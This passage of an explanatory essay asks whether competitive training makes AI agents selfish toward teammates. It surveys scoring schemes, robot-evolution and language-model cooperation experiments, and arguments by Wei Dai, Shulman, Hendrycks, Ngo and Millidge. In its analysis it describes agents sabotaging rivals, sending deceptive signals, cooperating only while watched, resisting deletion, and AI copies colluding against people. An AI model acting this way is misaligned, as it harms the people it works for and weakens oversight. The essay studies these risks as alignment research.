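| Relative: the agent's points minus its teammate's | −1 − 3 = −4 | −1 + 3 = +2 |
| Team: both agents' points added together | −1 + 3 = +2 | −1 − 3 = −4 |

Scoring an agent only on its own results discourages both helping and sabotaging a teammate, so it produces an agent that does neither. Scoring it relative to its teammate rewards sabotage and punishes help even more heavily. Scoring it on the team's results makes help worthwhile, even though helping still lowers the agent's own results by the same amount.

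Changing the training method would not change these results. If an agent with a relative score helps in 10 per cent of encounters and sabotages in another 10 per cent, its average score falls by 0.04 points for each percentage point increase in helping and rises by 0.02 points for each percentage point increase in sabotage. Gradient descent would follow those slopes, reducing helping twice as fast as it increased sabotage.

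An evolutionary method can find the same direction by testing variants. Suppose it makes four, each of which helps 1 percentage point more or less often and sabotages 1 point more or less often:

| Variant | Change in score, in hundredths of a point |
|---|---|
| More help, more sabotage | −2 |
| More help, less sabotage | −6 |
| Less help, more sabotage | +6 |
| Less help, less sabotage | +2 |

Evolution strategies multiply each variant's changes by its score and take the average. This gives (−2 − 6 − 6 − 2)/4 = −4 for helping and (−2 + 6 + 6 − 2)/4 = +2 for sabotage. These are the slopes gradient descent would have used. A genetic algorithm that copied only the best variant would also reduce helping and increase sabotage. Under team scoring, all three methods would do the opposite.

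Natural selection always compares individuals, because a variant succeeds by leaving more copies than others do. But sabotage harms only one rival at a time, so whether it helps the saboteur under such a comparison depends on the size of the population. In a population of *N* agents, the saboteur loses 1 point and the average of the others falls by 3/(*N* − 1). Sabotage therefore improves the saboteur's position relative to that average in a population of two or three, makes no difference with four, and worsens it with five or more. A developer could also introduce relative scoring by accident, by measuring each agent's own points but keeping the better agent of each pair that had worked together. This would compare agents in groups of two, where sabotage helps the saboteur.

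Some common training methods score each attempt relative to others without encouraging sabotage. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for its group. Kaya and Hashemi introduced a version of evolution strategies that scores each variant against the average of the others. In both cases, the attempts are separate, so one cannot affect another. The incentive would change if the variants shared an environment, for example by drawing on the same budget of computing time.

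The training method may still affect how a model exploits a badly designed score. When Qiu and colleagues trained models to give concise answers, the models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless a penalty was added, while those trained with evolution strategies behaved reasonably. The researchers think this is because evolution strategies favour settings at which a cluster of slightly different models scores well, and a loophole is less likely to work for all of them. That might protect against loopholes that only a few of those models can exploit, but it would not help much against sabotage under relative scoring, since an agent can hurt a rival without finding any loophole.

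### How evolution-like current practice is

Developers mostly train language models with gradients. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) described the current methods for adapting these models after initial training as exclusively gradient-based. Some methods borrow more from evolution, but they differ in what they select and how they score it.

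| Method | What it selects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Often nothing, since training keeps updating one model; some versions select between the new model and the old | Results against copies or earlier versions |
| Population-based training | A model together with its training settings | Any measure the developer chooses, such as accuracy or games won |
| AlphaEvolve | A computer program | How well the program solves a given problem |
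| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of an AI agent that writes software | Performance on programming tasks |
| Evolution strategies for language models | Random changes to a model's parameters | Correct answers or another task reward |

Self-play in a game like Go uses relative scoring, because one side's win is the other's loss. In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, a new network replaced the best one so far only if it won more than 55 per cent of the games between them. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped this test and kept updating a single network. Training remained competitive without selection between versions, because the scoring was still relative. Self-play can also use team scoring, if a developer has copies of a model play a co-operative game.

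Population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, resembles natural selection more closely. It trains many models at once, usually by gradient descent, and periodically overwrites the weaker models with copies of stronger ones. It also randomly changes the copies' training settings, such as their learning rates. A model's survival therefore depends on its rank. Models that play against each other can rise by making their rivals lose, but a model that trains alone can rise only by improving its own result.

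AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves programs and not the AI model that writes them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes modified versions, which an evaluator then scores. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) adds that the system ranks its stored programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when its database is full. Another paper that uses this approach, *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), searches for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without certain forbidden patterns. The programs that fill in these grids have no teammates to exploit. The paper also notes that AlphaEvolve does not train the language model on the problem. In AlphaEvolve, discarding a program therefore does not change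 the model's own behaviour.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies a similar search to an AI agent's own code. The agent rewrites its tools and procedures, but the underlying language model does not change. The system tests each new version on programming tasks, archives the ones that work, and picks later parents from the archive, favoring high scorers. It scores each agent alone, as the egg companies did when they tested hens in single cages, so the scores don't measure how an agent affects others.

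Evolution strategies change the language model itself, and researchers have recently made them practical for large models. Sarkar and colleagues used populations of up to 1,048,576 variants, compared with 1,440 in a well-known study from 2017. Kaya and Hashemi tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters on tasks that included school and competition mathematics. These experiments show that the method can teach skills, but they don't test whether it makes agents selfish, because each variant solved the problems by itself.

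The advantage of evolution strategies over reinforcement learning is uncertain. Qiu and colleagues tested both on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 37.3 per cent accuracy with evolution strategies and at most 14.8 per cent with reinforcement learning. Abdi and colleagues tested the same model with the same evolutionary code and got 53.0 per cent, but their reinforcement learning reached 56.4 per cent. Much of the advantage in the first study may therefore have come from its poor reinforcement learning result.

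Abdi and colleagues also found that as evolution strategies trained the model on the puzzle, its accuracy on an unrelated test fell by about 10 per cent from its best level. Accuracy stayed stable under reinforcement learning. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the model's parameters roughly a thousand times as far as reinforcement learning had. They had altered most of the parameters, while reinforcement learning had left about 95 per cent almost unchanged. If co-operative behaviour is as easy to disturb as the abilities in that test, evolving a model for one task could make it a worse teammate even without rewarding selfishness. The experiment did not measure co-operation. Its populations also had only 30 members, and larger ones might do less damage.

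## Experiments that evolve artificial agents

Since the 2000s, researchers have tested whether artificial agents that evolve or learn in groups become selfish towards each other. Most of these agents were far smaller than a language model. The most useful experiments keep the task the same and change which agents work together, or whose success determines which agents are copied. If selfishness appears under one arrangement but not another, the arrangement probably caused it.

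### Robots that could share food

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated small wheeled robots in groups of eight. Each group had a half-metre-square arena with eight pieces of food, and a robot earned credit by pushing a piece to the white wall. It could keep a credit of *c*, or give that up so that the other seven robots split a credit of *b* equally. A neural network with 33 connections steered the robot and decided whether it shared. The connections started with random values, and a robot's chance of passing them on depended on its own total credit, including any credit from other robots.

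Suppose that *c* is 1, *b* is 4 and each robot delivers one piece. If all eight share, each gets 4, compared with 1 if they all keep their food. But a single selfish robot in a group of sharers gets 5, and the others get about 3.4 each. Selfishness therefore benefits the individual but leaves the group with less in total.

Waibel and colleagues varied relatedness by putting different numbers of clones in each group. In a group of eight robots with seven clones, two robots picked at random are clones of each other three times out of four, so relatedness is about 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of *c* to *b*, and evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations under each combination.

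Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread when relatedness is greater than *c*/*b*, and the results matched this prediction in every case. When *c* was a hundredth of *b*, unrelated robots hardly ever shared, although sharing would have made them all much better off. At the same ratio, a relatedness of 0.25 was enough to make robots share most of their food. When relatedness equalled *c*/*b*, selection favoured neither choice, so populations drifted in different directions and average sharing stayed close to its starting level of 50 per cent.

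Waibel and colleagues selected robots on their individual scores, never groups as a whole, and the robots could not recognise their clones or remember what others had done. Generous robots still evolved, because much of what a robot gave away went to copies of itself. In a group of eight clones, a mutation that made one robot selfish made all eight selfish, so no robot could exploit the rest.

The researchers partly built this result into the experiment, since they set how much a robot lost by sharing and how much the others gained. But the rule's prediction held even though the robots' genes violated an assumption of Hamilton's original derivation, that each gene has a small effect. In the two combinations where the researchers tested single mutations, more than 40 per cent of the mutations changed a robot's performance by over a quarter. A more serious limit is that the robots could only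 keep or share, while advanced agents would have many other ways to help or exploit one another.

### Tokens and signals

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes earlier robots from the same research group, which worked in groups of ten and pushed small or large tokens to a wall. A robot could move a small token alone and earned a point only for itself. A large token needed at least two robots but earned a point for all ten. Pushing a large token therefore earned the group ten times as many points, but each robot that pushed it worked harder and gained no more than it would have from a small token.

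Unrelated robots specialised in small tokens, while clones mostly pushed large ones. When the arena contained only large tokens, the robots learned to work together to push them in all 20 runs. Relatedness mattered only when there were also small tokens, which gave each robot a better option it could pursue alone.

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar contrast in pairs of robots without memory. In all ten simulations with unrelated partners, the robots became efficient foragers that rarely helped. They helped less often than they would have by chance had they been unable to see their partner, so they had evolved to avoid helping. Robots that always worked with a clone of themselves helped often.

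In 2007 Floreano and colleagues studied whether robots would send each other honest signals. The robots carried lights that the others could see, and they searched an arena for food. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* explains that the arena also contained poison, which the robots could not tell apart from food. A robot that lit up beside the food would help the others find it but would then face more competition there. According to Floreano and Keller, related robots readily evolved to signal anyway, but unrelated robots never did when selection acted on individuals. A robot could also get more food by luring its rivals away from it, and *After 150 years of watching* notes that deceptive signals could evolve too.

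A robot can also protect its food by giving no signal. In 2009 Mitri, Floreano and Keller reported that robots with conflicting interests evolved to suppress information. Better discussion procedures might have helped the students in Stasser and Titus's experiment, who had no reason to hide what they knew, but robots like these would need to be scored differently before they would share information.

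Robots can also acquire a form of relatedness by learning from each other. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes swarms in which robots lower their own chance of survival to help the robots they share information with. AI agents that regularly copied each other's learned parameters might have a similar common interest, even if they started as different models.

Floreano and Keller also describe direct competition, in which a predator robot tried to touch a prey robot that was trying to escape. Predators learned to intercept the prey, prey learned to wait and then back away, and predators learned to lie in wait against a wall. None of these strategies lasted. At one stage the predators became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls, because the chase usually ended before they could hit one. Competitive training could erode teamwork in the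 same way, because nothing in the contest requires it.

### When own scoring leads to aggression

Reinforcement learning can produce conflict without any selection between agents. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents that each learned independently from their own reward. In a game called Gathering, an agent earns a point for every apple it picks up, and the apple grows back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Neither agent earns or loses points for this.

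An agent with its own score has no reason to sabotage a teammate if the sabotage brings it nothing, as in the previous section's scoring example. In Gathering, however, an agent that removes its rival can pick the rival's apples. Suppose an agent can collect at most one apple every five steps, and apples appear at the same rate. Two agents that share the apples equally will each get 2.5 in 25 steps, while an agent that has removed its rival will get 5. If apples appear twice as fast, both agents can collect at their maximum rate, so neither gains by attacking.

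The trained agents behaved much as this reasoning predicts. They used the beam more when apples were scarce and when a hit kept the rival away for longer. They also had a defensive reason to attack. When both agents attacked, they tended to take turns being absent, so each had some time alone with the apples. An agent that never attacked an aggressive rival got no time alone with them.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) hunt a third. When either wolf touches the prey, each wolf close enough to it receives a reward, which is larger if both are close enough. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger, and when they could share in it from further away. Some pairs met up before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

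Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more co-operative in Wolfpack. The researchers explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. In both games, the larger networks were better at learning the harder strategy. This gives little support to the idea that more capable agents are naturally more selfish, or to the idea that they outgrow selfishness.

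The agents played in pairs and were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Even so, a developer could accidentally create a similar situation by giving AI agents separate scores and a limited computing budget to share.

### Evolving what agents want

In the robot experiments, selection acted on behaviour. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, instead let agents learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning and used evolution to change what they found rewarding. Each agent's total reward was

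*r* = *r*ᴱ + *u*(*f*)

where *r*ᴱ is the reward the game gives the agent and *u* is an extra reward from a small neural network. In the more successful version, the network's input *f* recorded how well each of the five players had recently been doing. An apple counted fully when a player picked it up, and its weight then fell by 2.5 per cent per step, so that it had halved after about 27 steps. Depending on how the network evolved, an agent could come to enjoy other players' success, resent it or ignore it.

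The agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns that player nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and not at all in an area that players have stripped bare. Players could also give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points.

Wang and colleagues drew their players from a population of 50 agents and compared several arrangements:

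| Extra reward | How agents met | Result in Cleanup | Result in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At random | Group score near 0 | Group score of about 400, what players get by picking as fast as they can |
| None | Co-operative agents with each other | No better | No better |
| A separate network for each agent, scored on that agent's result | At random | No better | Moderately better |
| A separate network for each agent, scored on that agent's result | Co-operative agents with each other | Very high | Very high |
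| One network for all five players, scored on the group's result | At random | Very high | Very high |

When agents with separate networks met at random, the networks tended to become selfish as they evolved. Grouping co-operative agents together corrected this, because generous agents then mostly benefited others like themselves. But this grouping required a reliable measure of co-operativeness. In Cleanup, for example, the researchers counted how often an agent had cleaned in its last game. Agents that knew how the matching worked might clean only to appear co-operative.

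The shared network did not need such a measure. Wang and colleagues had all five players use the same network and also let the group's total decide whether it survived. The sharing may explain the result. Had the researchers scored the network on one player chosen at random, its expected score would have been a fifth of the group's total, so on average the same networks would have come out ahead. When every player shares one network, the group contains no other network to exploit, just as a group of eight cloned robots contains no competing version of a gene.

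The rest of each agent, including its learned behaviour and some of its training settings, still evolved according to its own score, yet the groups co-operated. A developer might therefore be able to keep some competition between agents without making them selfish, as long as the competition does not shape what they find rewarding. The experiment supports this only where agents know exactly how well everyone else is doing, as Wang and colleagues assumed. Real teammates could hide or misreport their results.

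### Teamwork in capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) gave evolved rewards a more demanding test in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. Their agents played a three-dimensional video game of capture the flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag and bring it home. Each agent saw only the screen and its game points, and acted and learned independently.

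The researchers trained 30 agents at the same time using population-based training, which replaces weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones. In each match an agent played alongside some members of this population and against others, so its teammate in one match could be its opponent in the next. Each agent also had its own internal reward, which turned events such as capturing a flag into a signal it could learn from. Evolution adjusted this reward to make the agent's team more likely to win.

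These agents competed for survival with the same agents they needed as teammates. But an agent could not improve its prospects by letting a teammate down, because they would lose the match together. The agents learned to defend their home base and to wait in the enemy's base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training they also learned to follow a teammate who was carrying the flag, but they later stopped.

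A pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. After practising for 12 hours against one pair of agents, two professional games testers won only 25 per cent of their games. Some of the agents' advantage came from fast reactions and accurate shooting. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents won less often but still did better than people.

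The agents could also play alongside humans, whom they had never met in training. A team of one human and one agent occasionally beat two agents, which two humans never did in the tournament. The agents therefore co-operated with whoever was on their team, even against other agents. But every agent evolved to win as part of a team, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have worked together if they had evolved to maximise their own points.

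### Strategies passed on in words

In experiments with language models, agents can inherit written advice instead of connections in a neural network. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used groups of 12 agents that all ran on the same model. Each agent began with 10 units of a resource and wrote itself a strategy. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents could give some of their resources to a partner, who received twice the amount given. No two agents met more than once, so an agent could not expect its partner to give anything back. But it could see what its partner had done in the previous round and some of the earlier donations that led up to it.

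After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents replaced the others, read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations. They compare this selection to users replacing an AI agent that does worse than its peers.

If nobody gives anything, each agent finishes with 10 units. If everyone always gives everything, they finish with an average of 30,720, because the total doubles every round after the first. But selection depends on rank, and giving one unit lowers the donor's total by 1 and raises the average of the other 11 agents by about 0.18. An agent that gives to everyone therefore falls behind unless its reputation brings it larger gifts.

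Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which their developers have since replaced, behaved very differently under this rule. Claude agents became much more co-operative in three of their five runs. GPT-4o agents became poorer over the generations in all five of theirs, though only slightly in absolute terms. Gemini's results varied, and co-operation collapsed in several promising runs. One Claude agent from the first generation planned to start by giving 40 per cent, and one from the tenth planned to give 62 per cent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 20 and 6 per cent.

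Small differences at the start may have had large effects. In Claude's successful runs, first-generation agents gave an average of 50 to 54 per cent, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that co-operation has to start above some threshold to survive, but five runs are too few to establish one.

The researchers also let agents spend their own resources to reduce a partner's, since punishment can help people maintain co-operation. Having this option made Claude agents richer, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent and lost much of their wealth.

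It is unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. In the best Claude run, more generous agents tended to survive in six of the ten generations. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models may have rewritten strategies to fit their existing tendencies, whichever agents survived. Since the models' parameters never changed, the experiment also cannot show how such selection would affect a model during training.

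### Rivalry between teams of language models

A more recent paper, *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), tested whether competition between groups makes language models co-operate within them. The idea came from research suggesting that repeated meetings and rivalry between groups sustain co-operation among people better together than separately. Six copies of one model, in two teams of three, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with no inheritance or selection. Two players who co-operated earned 3 points each, and two who defected earned 1 each. A player who defected against a co-operator earned 5, and the co-operator earned nothing. The researchers called the choices "action_a" and "action_b" to avoid prompting the models with familiar words.

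In the first version, everyone played everyone else and tried to get the highest personal score. In the second, agents played only against the other team and tried to get the highest team score. The third version had them play everyone and pursue both goals. The table gives the average share of choices that were co-operative:

| Model | Repeated play | Team rivalry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
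| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 co-operated most when the two conditions were combined, mainly because they co-operated more with teammates. Cogito did not follow this pattern. It also did worst on questions about the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect it was relying more on habits from training than on a strategy.

The experiment is weak evidence that rivalry itself increased co-operation, because the instructions and the opponents changed too. Agents in the rivalry version never met a teammate, while in the combined version 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates. To raise its team's score, an agent should co-operate in those matches, because two teammates earn 6 points together if both co-operate and fewer otherwise. If all matches were equally long and Phi4 still co-operated with outsiders 13 per cent of the time, it would reach its overall 43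 per cent by co-operating with teammates 88 per cent of the time. The whole increase could therefore be the result of Phi4 following its instructions.

Agents also co-operated more in the first round of the combined version, when they did not know who their opponent was. The same explanation may apply, because an unknown opponent could be a teammate in that version but not in the rivalry version. Tonini and Galke cite other simulations from 2025, by Willis and colleagues, as showing that prompts can steer populations of language-model agents towards co-operation.

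### Which change made the difference

Evolution produced both selfish and generous robots from the same neural networks and the same task. The outcome depended on whether an agent could leave more copies of itself by taking advantage of others in its group. Waibel's robots could not when their group members were clones, even though each robot had its own score. Jaderberg's agents could not because they won or lost as a team, even though their teammates were not clones. In simple settings, either high relatedness or a team score seems to be enough for co-operation. Payoffs also matter, because agents with plenty of apples or only large tokens had nothing to gain from selfishness.

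Language models complicate this because they have tendencies before selection begins. When Vallinder and Hughes applied the same selection rule to different models, the models moved in opposite directions. To predict how a language model would respond to competition, a developer would need to know what tendencies it had acquired in earlier training.

Unlike a robot with 33 connections, an advanced system could also work out how it is being scored. It might co-operate only while the team's result counted, then exploit its teammates once it could gain by doing so. Success under a team score would then be poor evidence of a lasting disposition to co-operate. Sabotaging rivals in a contest would likewise be poor evidence of lasting selfishness, because the agent may only be playing by the rules of that contest.

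A better test would train agents in a contest where they are scored relative to each other and sabotage can raise an agent's score, then put them in a team with a shared score and a different task. A comparison group could do the same tasks with a team score from the start. If the former rivals kept withholding information or obstructing each other when this lowered their own reward, competition would have given them a selfish disposition. If they quickly became as helpful as the comparison group, a developer could correct the problem by changing the score.

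## Whether competition would select for cooperation among AI copies

The objection's third premise is that selfish traits would show in how AI systems treat their AI teammates. Those teammates will often be copies of one model, because copying a trained model is easy. Waibel's cloned robots shared food even though each had its own score, which suggests that copies would cooperate. But the robots could only keep or share the food they found. An advanced agent may pursue goals, and two copies with the same goal can still seek different outcomes.

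### Goals that mention the agent

Suppose copies A and B have one coil of wire between them. A's machine would make 60 paperclips from it and B's would make 90. If each copy has the impersonal goal "that there be many paperclips", both want B to have the wire. If each has the goal "that I make many paperclips", A wants the wire for itself, because A would make 60 paperclips with it and none without it. The copies' goals conflict despite being worded identically, because "I" refers to a different agent in each.

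If there were plenty of wire, the second pair could ignore each other. The goal "that I make the most paperclips" would still put them in conflict, because only one can make the most, and A would gain by breaking B's machine. A comment on Wei Dai's (2019) *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* used a similar example to explain why people cooperate imperfectly. People value their own experiences, status and survival, so their interests only partly match those of their group.

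All copies of a model have the same weights (learned parameters), but each copy's goal could still be to finish a task itself, rather than for the task to be finished by any agent. When an agent trains alone, finishing a task satisfies both goals, so rewarding it does not favour either goal. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when another agent could do the work. A developer could test which goal an agent has by checking whether it hands its task to a copy that would do it better, when it would get no credit for doing so.

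Copies can also differ in more than their weights. A comment on *AGIs as collectives* lists nine degrees of sameness between AI systems, ranging from systems that are identical in every bit, to those that share weights but not memories, to those with entirely different designs. Two copies with the same weights could hold different information about a project. They could even have conflicting instructions, such as when one negotiates for a buyer and the other for the seller.

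### What training teaches identical copies

Training can make identical copies selfish or co-operative depending on how it assigns credit. In Tonini and Galke's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both co-operate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two copies of a model that each co-operate half the time would average 2.25 points each. If only one copy co-operated 51 per cent of the time instead, its own average would fall by 0.015 points. If both did, each would gain about 0.02.

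An evolutionary method can test variants of the weights by having each variant play against its own copy. Both players then change together, so the method favours co-operation even though it counts only one player's points. Reinforcement learning makes defection more likely if it credits each copy's choices only with that copy's points, because it then compares those choices with the other copy's behaviour held fixed. Since the copies share their weights, both become more selfish together. Crediting each choice with the two copies' combined points would make reinforcement learning favour co-operation too.

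Identical weights therefore protect a team only if the training accounts for the copies changing together. In the earlier example, where an agent met an unrelated teammate once, both methods pushed in the same direction because changing the agent did not change its teammate.

### Wei Dai's argument and the reply

Wei Dai expects AI systems to coordinate far more easily than people can. If each system ranks outcomes with a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a number, two systems could combine their formulas, build a successor that follows the combined formula, and hand it all their resources. He thought that systems that could merge this way would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. He was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who hoped that AI systems would respect human property because they would rely on the same laws in dealing with each other.

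Hanson replied in the comments that he found such superior coordination implausible on its face. He had written elsewhere that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, whereas Wei Dai thought that most of the difficulty comes from differences in values. Stasser and Titus's experiment supports Hanson, since the students in it failed to pool their facts even though none of them gained by hiding any. But free riding and office politics, the failings that the objection predicts, do come from conflicting interests.

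Other readers doubted that advanced AI systems would have explicit utility functions, so Wei Dai offered a more general argument. AI designers or evolution will eventually be able to search a much wider range of possible minds than biological evolution could, and some of those minds must be far better at coordinating than people are. Because coordination is a competitive advantage, the search will tend to find those minds, unless they have to give up something that matters more.

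A commenter who had summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, replied that a wider search does make co-operative minds easier to find, but that co-operation doesn't necessarily bring an advantage. The commenter argued that organisms that can benefit from others' co-operation without co-operating themselves will do so, because genes are selfish. Wei Dai answered that he had meant co-operation with some mechanism to make it mutual.

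The two arguments apply at different levels of selection. If firms keep or drop whole teams, teams that cooperate will spread, as Wei Dai expects. If firms pick individual agents out of mixed teams, the free riders in each team will do best, as the commenter expects. Price's equation adds these two effects together, so the outcome depends on their relative sizes.

Wei Dai's mechanism could make competition favor cooperation, but checking partners takes resources. Suppose agents in a large population meet in random pairs, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Inspectors give up 0.2 to check each partner, and they help unless they detect a free rider. If checks expose 90 per cent of free riders and no helpers are misclassified, inspectors do better than free riders once they make up more than a sixth of the population. If checks expose only half, inspectors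 must make up more than 70 per cent.

Once nearly every agent helps, however, one that helps without checking saves 0.2 each time. Such agents can spread until too few others are checking to keep free riders out. The commenter's point therefore applies to enforcement as well as to the original favour. A developer could solve this problem by paying for the checks, since agents would then save nothing by skipping them.

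*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, gives reasons to doubt that checks would work at all. It compares AI systems reading each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. AI systems may also struggle as much as people do to build realistic and secure test environments, which they would need to run a copy of another system and see what it would do. Similar training might give AI systems similar aims, but the post argues that people resemble each other even more, so this would not make AI systems better at coordinating than people.

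That last point does not hold for copies of one model, which are more alike than any two people. A copy can also partly predict a teammate's behaviour from its own, without understanding the model's weights. The doubts are stronger for models from different developers. A free rider can recognise the benefits of coordinating, and it gains even more if the others do the work. This is a problem for one answer to the question, which was that sufficiently intelligent AI systems would recognise those benefits.

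### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition among minds that can be copied would favour those willing to sacrifice themselves for their group. The minds he considered were uploads, or emulated human brains, which would start with all the self-interest that evolution gave people. His argument therefore implies that even if competitive training made AI systems as selfish as people, competition among copies would still favour teamwork.

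People work much better at some times than at others. The owner of an upload could save it at its most productive, run a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times on tasks that take less than an hour. An upload that feared deletion would try to escape, but one that cared mainly about its group's aims would accept deletion.

Shulman expected an unregulated market to turn this productivity into growth. Firms would keep adding uploads until wages only just covered the rent on the hardware. If the self-sacrificing uploads produced $30 worth of work an hour and the others $20, the first group could outbid the second for hardware at any rent between $20 and $30 an hour, and the second group could no longer afford the hardware they need to exist.

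Even an upload who cared only about her own future could want her copies to be loyal to each other. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, she is worse off whenever B gains 1 by making C lose 3. Shulman argued that her wishes are best served if B and C care equally about each other. A superorganism could also delete copies before their experiences changed their values, and start new ones from the saved version. Selection within the group would then have little variation to act on.

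Trained AI agents differ from uploads in ways that weaken part of this argument. A developer can already stop a running copy at the end of a task and start another from the same weights, whether or not the copy is willing to sacrifice itself. Willingness is an advantage only if agents can resist being stopped. Training could also discourage this willingness, since an agent that is switched off before it finishes loses its reward.

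Shulman saw that competition could also destabilise the group. Firms might fall behind if they refused to make software changes that raised output but risked altering an upload's values.

He also described how dangerous a loyal group could be to outsiders. In one example, a power could destroy its enemy with a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its population to retaliation. This would be a disaster for self-interested people, but a superorganism could treat the losses like its everyday deletions and replace them with new copies.

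### Who counts as kin

Hendrycks expects kinship to make AI systems favour one another over people. He writes that we are more closely related to cows than to any AI system, and that we would not want AI systems to treat us the way we treat cows. He expects selection between groups to have a similar effect, citing chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack other troops. He also thinks reciprocity could develop among AI systems even if it failed between AI systems and people.

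If Hendrycks is right, competition would make AI systems selfish towards people and better teammates for each other. That would be a safety concern, but it would also weaken the prediction that AI teams would repeat the failings of human teams.

But elsewhere in the same paper he warns that evolution could produce "a world full of AIs locked in perpetual conflict", because selfish individuals tend to exploit altruists. Both predictions could come true if AI systems cooperated within their own groups and fought other groups. It would then matter a great deal which systems belonged to the same group.

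Hendrycks treats AI systems in general as kin, but Hamilton's rule does not depend on overall similarity. Two strangers share nearly all their DNA, yet their relatedness is about zero, because they are no more alike than any other two people in the population. In the same way, if all the competing models have similar designs and learned from much the same text, this does not make any two of them kin. Copies of one model are kin when they compete with other models. (Hendrycks also states the rule backwards. He writes that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller.)

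Kin selection would lead copies of one company's model to favour each other over people, but also over a rival company's model. Any wider solidarity among AI systems would have to come from something else, such as reciprocity.

### Members trained individually

AI agents that start as copies can still have separate incentives. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo distinguishes a collective from a single system whose parts are all trained together on one objective. Training shapes each member of a collective individually, so members cooperate only where their own incentives favor it. They may also have conflicting goals.

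Ngo expects such a group to be hard to retrain for a common task, because a developer may not be able to tell which member deserves credit for the result. He cites a problem that Sunehag and colleagues discussed in 2017, in which one agent's early attempts at a new skill can get in the others' way. The group's reward then falls, and the agent learns to stop trying.

An agent that began checking its teammates' figures, for example, might slow everyone down at first and lower the team's score from 10 to 9. With practice, its checking might have raised the score to 12, but training would already have discouraged it. An observer could mistake the lack of checking for free riding, although the agent had never gained anything by leaving errors alone. Ngo thinks this problem would be particularly relevant if the team were made up of copies of an agent that had trained alone.

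### When competition produces recognisable values

Millidge (2025), in a workshop talk, argued that competition creates co-operation. A group that works together can defeat individuals who fight alone, and he thinks human kindness, friendship and even anger at cheats evolved because they help hold groups together. He expects societies of competing AI systems to develop similar values under similar conditions, where agents have roughly equal power, can gain from working together, and can communicate, remember how others behaved and punish those who defect.

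Millidge's last condition is that the agents must have limited computing power. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out every case in which stealing would benefit them. An AI system that could do so might co-operate only while it calculated that co-operating was in its interest. Millidge thinks such systems could still build something like a civilisation, and that defecting might never turn out to be their best option. But a team of such systems would be less dependable near the end of a project, when its members had little future co-operation to lose.

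Copies could also remove a limit on the size of organisations. Millidge gives the example of a pharaoh who must send a general to conquer new land but can't be sure the general won't try to replace him. An AI system could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge compares the result to the change from single cells to animals, and warns of "mind cancer", in which some copies start reproducing for their own benefit. Copies too far apart to communicate quickly would have more time to diverge.

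Several commenters on the talk objected that values like these need not extend to humans. One compared AI societies to corporations, which can build reputations and keep agreements without being worth caring about for their own sake. The comment is a strong objection to relying on competition for human safety, but it doesn't undermine the claim that AI teams would work well, because a team can function without caring about outsiders.

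### Three teams

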